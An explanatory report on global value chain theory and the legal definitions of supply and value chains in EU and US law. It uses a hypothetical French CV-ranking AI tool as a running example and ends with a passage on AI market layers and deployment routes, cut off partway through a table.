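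The CV tool passes the two-country test, but so would a tool that a French company built entirely in France except for a few hundred labels from Kenya. The test doesn't depend on how much the foreign stage contributes or who controls it. Antràs therefore also offers a narrower definition, limited to firms that repeatedly exchange customised inputs under contracts that are incomplete and hard to enforce.

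### Five forms of control

Some lead firms buy an input on the open market, others supervise a supplier closely, and others make the input themselves. Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon explained the choice in a 2005 article, "The governance of global value chains", using three variables:

- **Complexity of transactions:** how much the buyer and supplier must tell each other about the product and the way to make it.
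- **Codifiability:** how far they can put that information into a specification or standard that the supplier can follow without further discussion.
- **Capability of suppliers:** whether the available suppliers can meet the requirements.

Each variable is either high or low, and the combinations produce five forms of control.

| Form of control | Complexity | Codifiability | Supplier capability | Lead firm's power over the supplier |
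|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Low | High | High | Lowest |
| Modular | High | High | High | Low |
| Relational | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Captive | High | High | Low | High |
| Hierarchy | High | Low | Low | Highest |

In a **market** link, the product is simple and easy to describe, and many suppliers can make it. Buyers and suppliers coordinate mainly through price, and either side can easily switch to another partner. The French company buys its office laptops this way.

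In a **modular** link, the product is complicated but the buyer can specify it fully. The supplier is responsible for the process and uses machinery that serves many customers, so neither side is tied to the other. A chip designer that sends a finished design file to a manufacturer comes close to this, at least for older, well-understood kinds of chip.

In a **relational** link, the supplier is competent but the buyer can't write down everything it needs. The two firms have to talk often and rely on reputation, trust, or sometimes family and ethnic ties. Switching is expensive because a new partner would have to learn everything from scratch. If the French company worked with a firm of occupational psychologists to decide what makes a CV a strong match, the link would probably be relational.

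A **captive** link joins a lead firm to suppliers that can follow detailed instructions but cannot do the job without them. The lead firm monitors these suppliers closely, and they depend on it for most of their sales. The Kenyan contractor would fit if it followed the French company's manual to label CVs, worked under that company's supervision, and had no other major customer.

In a **hierarchy**, the lead firm does the work in-house because it can't codify a complex task and can't find a supplier able to work out how to do it. If the labelling manual failed to capture what a good match is, the theory predicts that the French company would give the job to its own staff.

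The table shows five of the eight possible combinations of its three variables, which take two values each. Two of the missing combinations pair a simple transaction with information that nobody can write down, which hardly ever happens. In the third, the task is simple and well specified but the suppliers still can't do it, so the buyer goes elsewhere and they don't join the chain.

The link between a buyer and a supplier can change form. Gereffi and Fernandez-Stark describe how growers of fresh produce once sold their harvest to the highest bidder, with no direct relationship to the buyer. Demands for food safety and traceability made the transactions more complex, and buyers began to dictate what the growers produced and under what conditions. The Kenyan contractor's link could change in the opposite direction, from captive to modular, if the contractor became more capable by learning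 to write its own labelling manuals and found five more customers.

Altenburg (2006), in *Governance Patterns in Value Chains*, considers the typology useful but thinks it lacks predictive power, because it leaves out many of the things that influence how firms source their inputs. In the CV tool example, access to the US firm's model is a complex service, but an API codifies it well and the supplier is highly capable, so the table classes the link as modular, with little power on either side. Yet the seller has the power, because the French company has only one model supplier and would find it expensive to switch. The typology's three variables don't include the number of suppliers or the buyer's cost of switching.

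The theory also describes relations between pairs of firms, whereas the French company may have more power than the Kenyan contractor and less than the US model firm. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) applies global value chain analysis to AI and likewise expects a model developer's relations with the firms that use its models to vary.

### Upgrading

Lead firms matter to development economists because they influence which suppliers can move up. Upgrading means moving to activities that bring a firm or country more value, such as higher profits, better skills or more secure orders. Humphrey and Hubert Schmitz distinguished four kinds in 2002, and the Kenyan contractor could attempt any of them:

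- **Process upgrading** makes the same thing more efficiently, for instance with software that catches inconsistent labels.
- **Product upgrading** means a more sophisticated product, such as labels for medical images.
- **Functional upgrading** adds new tasks, such as writing the manual or testing the finished tool for bias.
- **Chain upgrading** takes the firm's skills into another industry, perhaps the checking of insurance claims.

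Gereffi and Fernandez-Stark give the example of Torreón, a Mexican city that makes blue jeans. In 1993 its factories mostly sewed together parts that American firms had already cut. By 2000 they also provided trim, finishes and distribution, and had more than two dozen foreign customers, up from four. Employment had risen from 12,000 to an estimated 75,000. Then American demand fell and Chinese competition grew, and by 2004 employment was down to 40,000. The factories had gained functions, but American buyers still owned the brands and could move their orders.

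The "smile curve" describes a pattern in which research and design at one end of a chain and marketing and services at the other add a lot of value, while manufacturing in the middle adds little. Chip manufacturing is an exception. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes chips that other firms design, and in recent years it has kept more than half of its revenue after paying the direct costs of production. Its process is very hard to copy, and that seems to matter more than its position in the middle of the chain.

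Bair, Mahutga and colleagues, in *Capitalist Crisis in the "Age of Global Value Chains"*, criticise the World Bank's 2020 report for presenting upgrading as a ladder of steps, much as older theories held that every country would modernise through the same stages. Torreón's experience partly supports this criticism, since the city climbed several steps and still lost almost half its jobs.

### Counting value once

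Ordinary trade statistics are poorly suited to global value chains because customs officers record a product's full price each time it crosses a border. Suppose country A makes chips entirely from its own resources and exports them to country B for 40. B puts them into servers, adding 60 of value, and exports the servers to country C for 100.

| | Gross exports | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 40 |
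| Country B | 100 | 60 |
| **Total** | **140** | **100** |

The value of the chips appears in A's exports and again in B's, so total exports count the 40 twice. Value added, by contrast, is money that somebody keeps, which the Japan Economic Foundation explains as wages, profits and taxes. C's customs records show imports of 100 from B and none from A, although 40 of what C pays ends up in A. A tariff by C on goods from B would therefore hurt A's chipmakers too.

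Economists describe each country's position with two ratios. Backward participation is the share of foreign value in a country's exports, which for B is 40/100, or 40 per cent. Forward participation is the share of a country's exported value that other countries use in their own exports. For A it is 40/40, or 100 per cent, because B re-exports every chip inside a server, and for B it is zero, because C keeps the servers.

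Real chains contain loops. Suppose A's chipmakers run their factories on B's servers and spend 10 cents on them for every dollar of chips. If *x* is B's output of servers and *y* is A's output of chips, then:

*y* = 0.4*x* and *x* = 100 + 0.1*y*

Solving these gives *x* ≈ 104.2 and *y* ≈ 41.7. A now keeps 90 cents of each dollar of chips, or 37.5, and B keeps 60 cents of each dollar of servers, or 62.5. Value added still totals 100, but gross exports rise to about 145.8 because some value now crosses the border between A and B more than once. B's backward participation falls to 37.5 per cent.

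Statisticians solve the same problem with thousands of equations, one for each industry in each country. *Tracing Value-added and Double Counting in Gross Exports* (Koopman, Wang and Wei, 2012) shows how to split a country's exports into value added, by source, and the parts that official figures count more than once. Such double counting is common in the chip trade. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, notes that many of the chips the United States imports were made in the United States and sent abroad only for packaging.

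Two OECD reports from 2026 define forward participation differently. *Trends in Global Value Chains* uses the definition above, while *Global value chain repositioning* defines it as the share of a country's value added that ends up in foreign consumption or investment. If B made nothing but these servers, its forward participation would be zero under the first definition and 100 per cent under the second.

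### What the figures show

*Recent Developments in Global Value Chains* (Baatar, Lumba and Mariasingham, 2025) reports that trade in which value crosses at least two borders made up 46.3 per cent of world trade in 2024, down from a peak of 48 per cent in 2022. The OECD instead measures trade in inputs as a share of world output, and finds that this share was steady at about 17 per cent in 2024 after adjusting for price changes. The two results are compatible, since Baatar and colleagues use current prices and the OECD's measure also falls in current prices, partly because it follows the price of commodities such as oil.

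Electronics depends on foreign inputs more than most industries. The OECD puts trade in inputs for information technology and electronics at more than 35 per cent of the industry's gross output in 2024. Its experimental estimates show that the domestic share of the value of electronics exports rose modestly between 2022 and 2024. According to the OECD, chip production is concentrated in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, which together hold nearly 90 per cent of the world's capacity for making wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. That figure measures how much factories could make, not how much value they add.

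Antràs warns that the underlying tables group industries broadly and depend on strong assumptions about which country's inputs go where. The tables can show how much "fabricated metal products" contribute to American cars, but not where the windshield wipers come from. Chip figures also group products broadly. *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, uses an industry category that also includes other electronic components and boards.

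Antràs cites a well-known study in which Jason Dedrick, Kenneth Kraemer and Greg Linden broke down the $299 price of an iPod. Apple kept about $80, and the workers and firms that assembled it in China received only a few dollars.

A stage that adds only a small share of a product's value can still have a large effect on the people the product touches. Suppose that all 30 of the French company's purchased inputs come from abroad, and that 4 of the 30 pays for the Kenyan labels. The company's export of 100 to the Dutch employer then has a backward participation of 30 per cent, and Kenya accounts for at most 4 of those percentage points. Yet those labels may be the reason the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment.

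### Where the concept fails as a legal tool

Global value chain analysis identifies who has economic power, but a court or regulator needs to know which legal person owes a duty, to whom, and under which country's law.

A global value chain isn't a legal person, so it cannot be sued or fined. The companies in it can be, but the law generally holds each one responsible for its own acts and not for those of an independent supplier. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Survivors and relatives sued the Canadian retailer Loblaw, which sold clothes made in one of the building's factories. A value chain analyst would call Loblaw a lead firm in a buyer-driven chain, but the Ontario courts dismissed the case, in part because Loblaw did not control the factory's owners, its workers or the building.

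Economists see a multinational group as one firm under a single management, the form of control they call hierarchy. But in law the same group may be a parent and fifty subsidiaries, and the parent is not usually liable for what a subsidiary owes. Multinationals and their foreign affiliates account for more than half of world exports, according to the OECD's *Global value chains remain at record highs in 2024 despite global shocks* (2026).

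A contract generally binds only the parties to it, but a lead firm can influence companies several tiers away. The US model firm might forbid certain uses of its model and leave the cloud host to pass on the rule. The French company would then have to redesign its tool, though it had never signed anything with the US firm. A rejected applicant has no contract with any of these companies. This influence is even harder to trace through contracts under Antràs's narrower definition, which concerns relationships where contracts leave much unsaid and the instructions that matter may be given by phone.

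Value-added statistics can assign part of a product's value to Kenya, but they don't determine whether a French court should apply Kenyan or French law to the data labellers' working conditions. The German discount retailer KiK bought most of the output of a clothing factory in Karachi where a fire killed more than 250 people in 2012. That relationship is close to what global value chain theory calls a captive link. Four Pakistani plaintiffs sued KiK in Dortmund, but in 2019 the court dismissed their claim because the time limit under Pakistani law had passed.

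A further practical difficulty is that codifiability and capability are matters of degree, and they change. If the French company's duties towards the Kenyan contractor depended on the link being captive, they might lapse when the contractor found a second large customer. The parties could also argue about which firm leads the chain, because the US firm controls the technology, the French company designs the product and instructs the labellers, and the Dutch employer decides how to use the scores. Due diligence statutes avoid much of this by placing duties on companies above a certain size, whether or not they lead a chain.

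Legislators or judges can make the law follow economic control. EU competition law treats a parent company and a subsidiary under its decisive influence as a single undertaking, and the European Commission can fine the parent for the subsidiary's part in a cartel. But the rule depends on influence within a corporate group. The French company and the Kenyan contractor have different owners, so they would not become one undertaking just because the French company bought nearly everything the contractor produced.

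## How statutes outside AI law define their chains

Legislators can avoid arguments about who leads a chain by defining the chain in the statute. These definitions vary because the laws have different purposes. In industrial policy, the definition determines which firms can receive public money or must answer officials' questions in a shortage. In due diligence law, it sets how far beyond its own operations a company must look for harm. In security law, it helps a government decide which suppliers to reject.

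### Two chains in the EU Chips Act

The European Union adopted the *Chips Act* (2023) after severe chip shortages, aiming to expand production in Europe and prepare for the next shortage. Article 2 defines the semiconductor supply chain and the semiconductor value chain separately.

The supply chain covers everything involved in producing chips, from raw materials and factory equipment through design and fabrication to assembly, testing and packaging (enclosing the chip in a protective case). The value chain covers the same stages but runs from a chip's conception to its end use and beyond, so it also includes research, the integration of chips into finished products, and the reuse and recycling of old chips.

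In the CV tool's case, the US chip designer and the Taiwanese chipmaker belong to both chains. A company that builds their chips into servers for the cloud host belongs only to the value chain.

The Act lets the Commission demand information from firms along the supply chain during a semiconductor crisis. Such a crisis exists when serious disruptions in the chain, or serious obstacles to trade in chips, cause shortages that badly harm critical sectors. The Council of the EU may then activate a "crisis stage" of up to 12 months, during which the Commission may ask these firms about their production capacity and current disruptions. The Commission can fine a firm that gives misleading answers or misses the deadline without a good reason. To prepare, national authorities keep contact lists of the supply chain firms in their territory.

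In the EU Chips Act, the value chain matters mainly for funding and voluntary cooperation. Up to €3.3 billion of EU funding supports research and new capacity throughout the value chain, and start-ups anywhere along it can seek finance from the Chips Fund. To get a special status that brings faster permits, a new factory must clearly benefit the EU's value chain. The Commission monitors the value chain, but firms can decline to answer its questions except in a crisis.

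A start-up that builds servers could therefore seek public finance under the Act without having to answer the Commission's questions in a crisis. The split makes sense because the Commission needs to know how many chips factories can make during a shortage, and a server builder can only report how many chips it is short of.

The Act's strongest power does not depend on either chain. In a crisis, the Commission may require a factory with the special status, or a firm that accepted the possibility when it took public support, to put certain orders ahead of all others. It may also require this of a chip firm in the EU that another country has told to prioritise certain orders, if that country's requirement significantly affects critical sectors.

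### The proposed Chips Act 2.0

The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed on 3 June 2026, would repeal the 2023 Act but keep both definitions, changing only "manufacturing equipment" to "semiconductor manufacturing equipment". The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

The proposal would keep the same definitions but extend some duties to firms beyond the end of the supply chain. The Commission could label an industry that uses chips "risk-prone" and recommend precautions. If firms did not adequately follow the recommendations, the Commission could require them to find a second supplier or build up stocks. The proposal names carmaking and data centres among the industries most exposed to shortages, so a cloud host could have to stockpile chips that it neither designs nor makes.

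The proposal would also give the value chain a new use by defining a "domestic undertaking" as a firm in the semiconductor value chain that meets tests of ownership and control. Firms from countries that have a free trade agreement with the EU or have signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement would also qualify. Public bodies buying equipment for critical sectors could ask bidders what share of their chip suppliers are domestic, but could not use the answer to decide who wins the contract.

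Even this document uses "value chain" in two senses. To show Europe's dependence on others, the Commission states that the EU produces less than 10 per cent of the world's semiconductors. In the footnote explaining which firms that figure covers, the "value chain" stops at the companies that assemble and test chips, which is roughly where the legal definition of the supply chain stops.

The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act (2024) uses "value chain" in a third sense. Its "raw materials value chain" consists of exploration, extraction, processing and recycling, and leaves out the manufacture and use of products made from refined metals. The Act also sets targets for 2030, by which time the EU should be able to extract at least 10 per cent, process at least 40 per cent and recycle at least 25 per cent of the strategic raw materials it consumes each year.

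### From "value chain" to "chain of activities"

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760*, usually called the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires very large companies to look for and address harm to people and the environment. The duty covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries, and the business partners in its "chain of activities".

The Commission's 2022 proposal used "value chain", which included the use and disposal of a company's products. Some governments in the Council wanted to cover the whole value chain, and others only the supply chain. In December 2022 the Council settled on "chain of activities" as a neutral term and left out the use of products altogether. The final directive kept the term.

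Upstream, the chain includes business partners' work related to producing the company's goods or providing its services, such as design, extraction, manufacture, transport and the supply of parts. The directive also covers "indirect" business partners, which have no contract with the company, so a phone maker's chain can extend through several tiers of suppliers to a cobalt mine.

Downstream, it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product, and only when a partner does this for the company or on its behalf. It includes a warehouse that the phone maker pays to store its phones, but appears to exclude a shop that buys the phones and resells them on its own account, as well as anyone who uses them. The downstream part mentions products but not services, so it does not cover an employer's use of an online CV-ranking service. It also excludes weapons and other export-controlled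 products once the authorities have approved their export.

### What Omnibus I changed

In February 2026 the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, cut back the due diligence duties. The environmental law charity ClientEarth compares the two versions in ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026). The main changes are:

| | 2024 directive | After Omnibus I |
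|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| First step in finding harm | Mapping operations and business partners | Scoping the general areas where harm is likely |
| Internal checks on whether measures work | Every year | Every five years |
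| Last resort with a harmful partner | Suspend or end the relationship | Suspend the relationship |
| Cap on fines | At least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover | 3 per cent |
| Civil liability | Common EU rules | National law |

This table omits the definition of "chain of activities" because Omnibus I did not amend it. The chain covers the same activities as before, but fewer companies have to examine their chains, and those that do begin with a less thorough search.

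Under the original text, a company would have started by mapping its operations and partners. It now starts with a scoping exercise, which uses only reasonably available information, such as independent reports and complaints. The aim is to find the countries, industries or types of product where harm is most likely and most severe. The company then assesses those areas in depth. It may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get it another way.

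Early proposals would have focused the search on direct suppliers. The final text instead lets a company start with its direct partners if it finds equally likely or equally severe harm in several areas, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. Suppose a clothing brand finds a risk of forced labour on cotton farms four tiers up and a risk of late overtime payments at the factory that sews its shirts. If forced labour is both more likely and more severe, the brand can't use this rule to examine the factory first. ClientEarth expects that companies will rarely be able to show that two harms are equal.

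ClientEarth estimates that the new thresholds remove about 70 per cent of the companies originally covered, leaving roughly 1,500. It objects that international standards base due diligence on risk rather than company size, and that the change exempts many businesses in high-risk industries such as mining and textiles. The Omnibus directive justifies the thresholds on the ground that the largest companies have the most influence over their value chains and the most resources. Both arguments have merit. A mining company with 800 employees has no duties of its own under the directive, even if its mines are dangerous, but it can still be scrutinised if it supplies a company that does.

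The amendments took effect on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 26 July 2028 to write them into national law (Latham & Watkins, *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, 2026). Companies do not have to comply until July 2029.

### Sustainability reporting and the German act

EU sustainability reporting still uses "value chain". The first reporting standards, which the Commission adopted in 2023, define it as the activities, resources and relationships behind a company's products, from their conception to their consumption and end of life. A company must therefore report on customers who use its products, even though the due diligence directive excludes them from its chain of activities.

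The reporting rules also cover more companies than the due diligence directive does. After Omnibus I, they apply to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. A company with 3,000 employees and €800 million in turnover would have to publish information about its value chain, but the due diligence directive would not require it to prevent harm there.

Omnibus I also limits what companies can demand from others for these reports. A firm with up to 1,000 employees may refuse to give more information than a voluntary reporting standard specifies, and the reporting company may fill the gaps with estimates. Legislators can define a longer chain when companies only have to publish what they know or can estimate about it.

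Germany's Supply Chain Act, in force since 2023, defines a long supply chain but imposes weaker duties further along it. It applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. The chain includes every step, at home or abroad, needed to make a company's products or provide its services, from the extraction of raw materials to delivery to the end customer. On paper, it extends further downstream than the EU's "chain of activities", because it includes delivery to the end customer and covers services as well as goods.

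The duties are narrower. A company must analyse the risks in its own business and at its direct suppliers at least once a year. It must examine an indirect supplier only when it has concrete indications of a possible violation at that supplier. A federal agency can fine companies that fail to do this, but the Act creates no new right for victims to sue.

Member states may not use the due diligence directive as a reason to lower existing protection. Omnibus I added an exception that lets them adjust their own due diligence laws to match the directive, particularly on which companies those laws cover. Germany could therefore raise its threshold from 1,000 employees to 5,000. ClientEarth argues that governments should interpret the exception narrowly.

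### Supply chain risk in US procurement law

Two US statutes let federal agencies exclude a technology supplier because of "supply chain risk". Both concern tampering, not shortages. Each lists the stages at which someone might interfere with a product, but neither defines the supply chain itself.

The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, protects the military's national security systems, such as those for intelligence and commanding forces. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 law and protects the information technology that federal agencies buy, including software and cloud services.

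| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The heads of the Defense Department and the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, secretly add a harmful function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, secretly add a harmful function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
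| Stages covered | Design to maintenance | Design to disposal |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required | Notice and 30 days to respond, which an agency can postpone if the need is urgent |

Under either statute, an agency can refuse to buy from a supplier and order its contractors not to use that supplier. It must first find, in writing, that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

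In July 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides then disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

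When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both statutes. This restricted the military's use of Claude and stopped defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit). It challenged the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

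In San Francisco, the government argued that Anthropic posed a credible threat, while Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for publicly criticising the Trump administration. At a July 2026 hearing, the judge seemed unconvinced by the government's argument, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. In August the judge ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

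On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation, by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national security risk that the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Eastman (2026), whose commentary *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* supports the ruling, the Pentagon's central point was that it has a right not to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

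Because the two rulings concern different designations, the victory in San Francisco did not remove the restrictions that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary, whom the administration now calls the Secretary of War, "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the Secretary did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

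Much of the dispute depends on how broadly to read the list of harmful acts. "Sabotage" and the malicious addition of a function both suggest hostile intent. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly during contract talks, which is very different from hiding a harmful function in a product. But section 4713 covers "any person" and ends its list with the broad phrase "otherwise manipulate". A commander who loses a tool during an operation also faces the same problem whatever the supplier's motive.

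The judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling. The legal commentator Kevin Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that Congress's words point to a different set of threats. Courts normally use dictionaries to interpret words that a statute leaves undefined, but dictionaries are less helpful for deciding how far a general phrase extends beyond the specific acts listed before it.

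The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, an openly stated limit on how a customer may use a product can count as a supply chain risk, even when the supplier delivers on time and nobody has tampered with the product.

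### Where each chain ends

| Law | Term | Last stage covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Act | Semiconductor supply chain | Packaging | Compulsory questions in a crisis |
| Chips Act | Semiconductor value chain | Recycling | Funding, monitoring and voluntary questions |
| Critical Raw Materials Act | Raw materials value chain | Recycling, but without manufacture or use | Targets for EU capacity |
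| Due diligence directive | Chain of activities | Distribution on the company's behalf | A duty to find and address harm |
| EU reporting standards (2023) | Value chain | End of the product's life | A duty to publish information |
| German Supply Chain Act | Supply chain | Delivery to the end customer | A duty to find and address harm, strongest for direct suppliers |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Supply chain risk | Maintenance | Exclusion from national security systems |
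| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Supply chain risk | Disposal | Exclusion from federal technology purchases |

A firm that dismantles the cloud host's old servers and recovers the chips and metals is outside the supply chain in both the Chips Act and the German act. In US law, the chain in section 3252 ends before this work, but section 4713 covers it, perhaps because someone could copy data from a discarded machine.

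The laws that use "value chain" also differ in what they cover, although all three include recycling. The company that built the servers is in the Chips Act's value chain but outside the one in the Critical Raw Materials Act. A lawyer would have to read each statute's definition of "supply chain" or "value chain" to know whether it covered either firm.

A statute's definition of the chain sets the outer limit of a duty, and other provisions determine how much of the chain the duty covers. The German act's definition includes indirect suppliers, but the act rarely requires a company to examine them. Omnibus I removed most companies from the scope of the due diligence directive without changing its definition of the chain.

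## The AI value chain: layers, actors and routes to the user

The EU AI Act does not define the "AI value chain", whereas the Chips Act defines where its supply chain ends. Working out whom the AI Act's term might cover therefore has to start with which firms in the market supply which parts, and how a model gets from the company that trained it to the people who use it.

### Five layers

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, divide the AI market into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) explain why a few firms dominate most of these layers.

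**Chips.** Nvidia designs chips and has other companies make them. It had over 90 per cent of the AI chip market and kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of sales after paying direct costs. Its chips were originally for video games, but they suit AI because they can do thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia bundles them with CUDA, a software platform that has become the standard way to program such chips, so changing supplier is expensive.

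**Cloud computing.** Gambacorta and Shreeti's figures gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google nearly three-quarters of the market. *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), by the market research firm Synergy Research Group, gives them 63 per cent of business spending in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61 per cent two years earlier. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Synergy's figure was 67 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that Google gained three percentage points in a year and Amazon lost three, while Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. Customers stay with their providers partly because they are charged for moving data out.

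**Training data.** This layer includes text, images and video, along with services such as the Kenyan contractor's labelling. It is less concentrated, but as usable public data runs short, firms with data from their own users gain an advantage. Some model developers also buy stakes in their suppliers. Cen and colleagues report that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025. Scale AI had prepared training data for Meta's competitors Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

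Only a few firms made the more than 300 general-purpose AI models on the market, because training one requires a large investment before the first sale.

**Applications.** This layer includes the French company and a wide range of tools for particular uses. A single product can still win most of a narrow market, as ChatGPT did with 60 per cent of the chatbot market in 2024.

Cen and colleagues measure concentration the same way in each of these layers. They take each company's share of a layer's publicly reported ties, such as supply deals, partnerships and investments, then square the shares and add them up. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. For example, if four companies each have a quarter of the ties, the squares add up to a quarter, and the result is four.

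| Part of the network | Companies | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | 740 | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 28 |

This analysis counts small and large deals equally, and Cen and colleagues expect that revenue figures would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The best-connected tenth of companies has a growing share of all ties, but the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same level of concentration has also grown, which suggests that concentration is falling. Both can happen when many companies with few ties join a network that has a well-connected core.

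The choice of measure also affects which countries appear to lead. In *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) count 1,246 companies that produce AI or its inputs, nearly 700 of them in the United States and around 250 in China. Atradius, a credit insurer, looks at trade in goods and concludes in *Concentration risks in the global AI supply chain* (2026) that Asian economies dominate. Rishabh and Shreeti's BIS count leaves out companies worth less than $500 million and those that only use AI, so it would not include the Dutch employer and probably not the French company or the Kenyan contractor.

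### Companies in several layers

Large companies rarely stay in one layer. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, used a language model to analyse the annual filings of the largest listed US AI firms. The average firm worked in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now works in three or four. In recent years these firms also made nearly 70 per cent of AI producers' deals with model developers and a third of those with application makers.

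Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a "cloud-model-data loop". A company with its own cloud and data can train better models, and their users generate more data for the next version. The French company's cloud host could therefore also sell a recruiting tool, in which case the French company would depend on a competitor for its largest input.

Some firms have stayed specialised, including the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print circuits on chips. But in 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French model developer, for a stake of about 11 per cent, and the two agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products and operations. ASML is therefore both upstream of Mistral, as a supplier to chip factories, and downstream of it, as a customer.

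These ties can change within months. Gambacorta and Shreeti reported in 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. An April 2026 document collected by Cen and colleagues describes the partnership as no longer exclusive, and their data also show OpenAI offering its models through Google Cloud.

### Routes from a model to a product

A company that wants to put AI in a product can train its own model or use someone else's. The choice determines who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that control its output.

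| Route | Who runs the model | What the product's maker can change | What the model's developer can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | The product's maker | Everything | The developer and the product's maker are the same firm |
| Developer's API | The developer | The text it sends, and sometimes the model through fine-tuning | Monitor use, replace the version or cut off access |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud host | Much the same, with the host's extra tools | Whatever its agreement with the host allows |
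| Open weights | The product's maker, or a host of its choice | The weights themselves | Enforce the licence and publish new versions |

Fine-tuning can accompany any of these routes. The French company uses a marketplace and fine-tunes the model there.

According to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a developer can supervise its customers more closely through an API than after a full release. Suppose the US model firm discovers that its model undervalues CVs with gaps in employment. If customers use the firm's own API, it can correct the model for all of them at once. If they have downloaded the weights, it can publish a corrected version, but each customer has to install it. However, those customers have a copy that nobody else can alter or switch off.

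Marketplaces have become an important route to users because they offer many developers' models alongside the computing power to run them. Meyers and colleagues counted more than 130 models on Google's Model Garden and more than 1,700 on Microsoft's Azure catalogue. Hugging Face, a public repository, offers even more, but without the same attached computing power. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run marketplaces, were among the organisations that gave their paper support or input.

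A marketplace can leave a developer far removed from the businesses that rely on its models. Cen and colleagues record, for example, that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accesses OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft.

### The seven configurations of Engler and Renda

In September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, Engler and Renda published *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early and systematic attempt to sort these arrangements. They define the AI value chain as the steps by which one or more organisations build a particular AI system and bring it into use. The draft Act assumed a straight line from one provider to one user, but they identified seven configurations, most of which are more complicated than that. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped to fund the study.

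| Type | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal development | One company builds a system and uses it | A warehouse operator's software for assigning tasks |
| 2. Contracting | A contractor builds a system that the client puts into use | Fraud detection inside a bank's software |
| 3. Restricted access | A developer sells access through an app or API, and clients cannot alter the model | Facial recognition |
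| 4. Software with AI code | A vendor supplies the code, and the client's data trains the model | Software that helps US colleges set tuition prices |
| 5. Learning systems | A vendor's product keeps learning from the client's data | Amazon's Alexa adapting to a voice |
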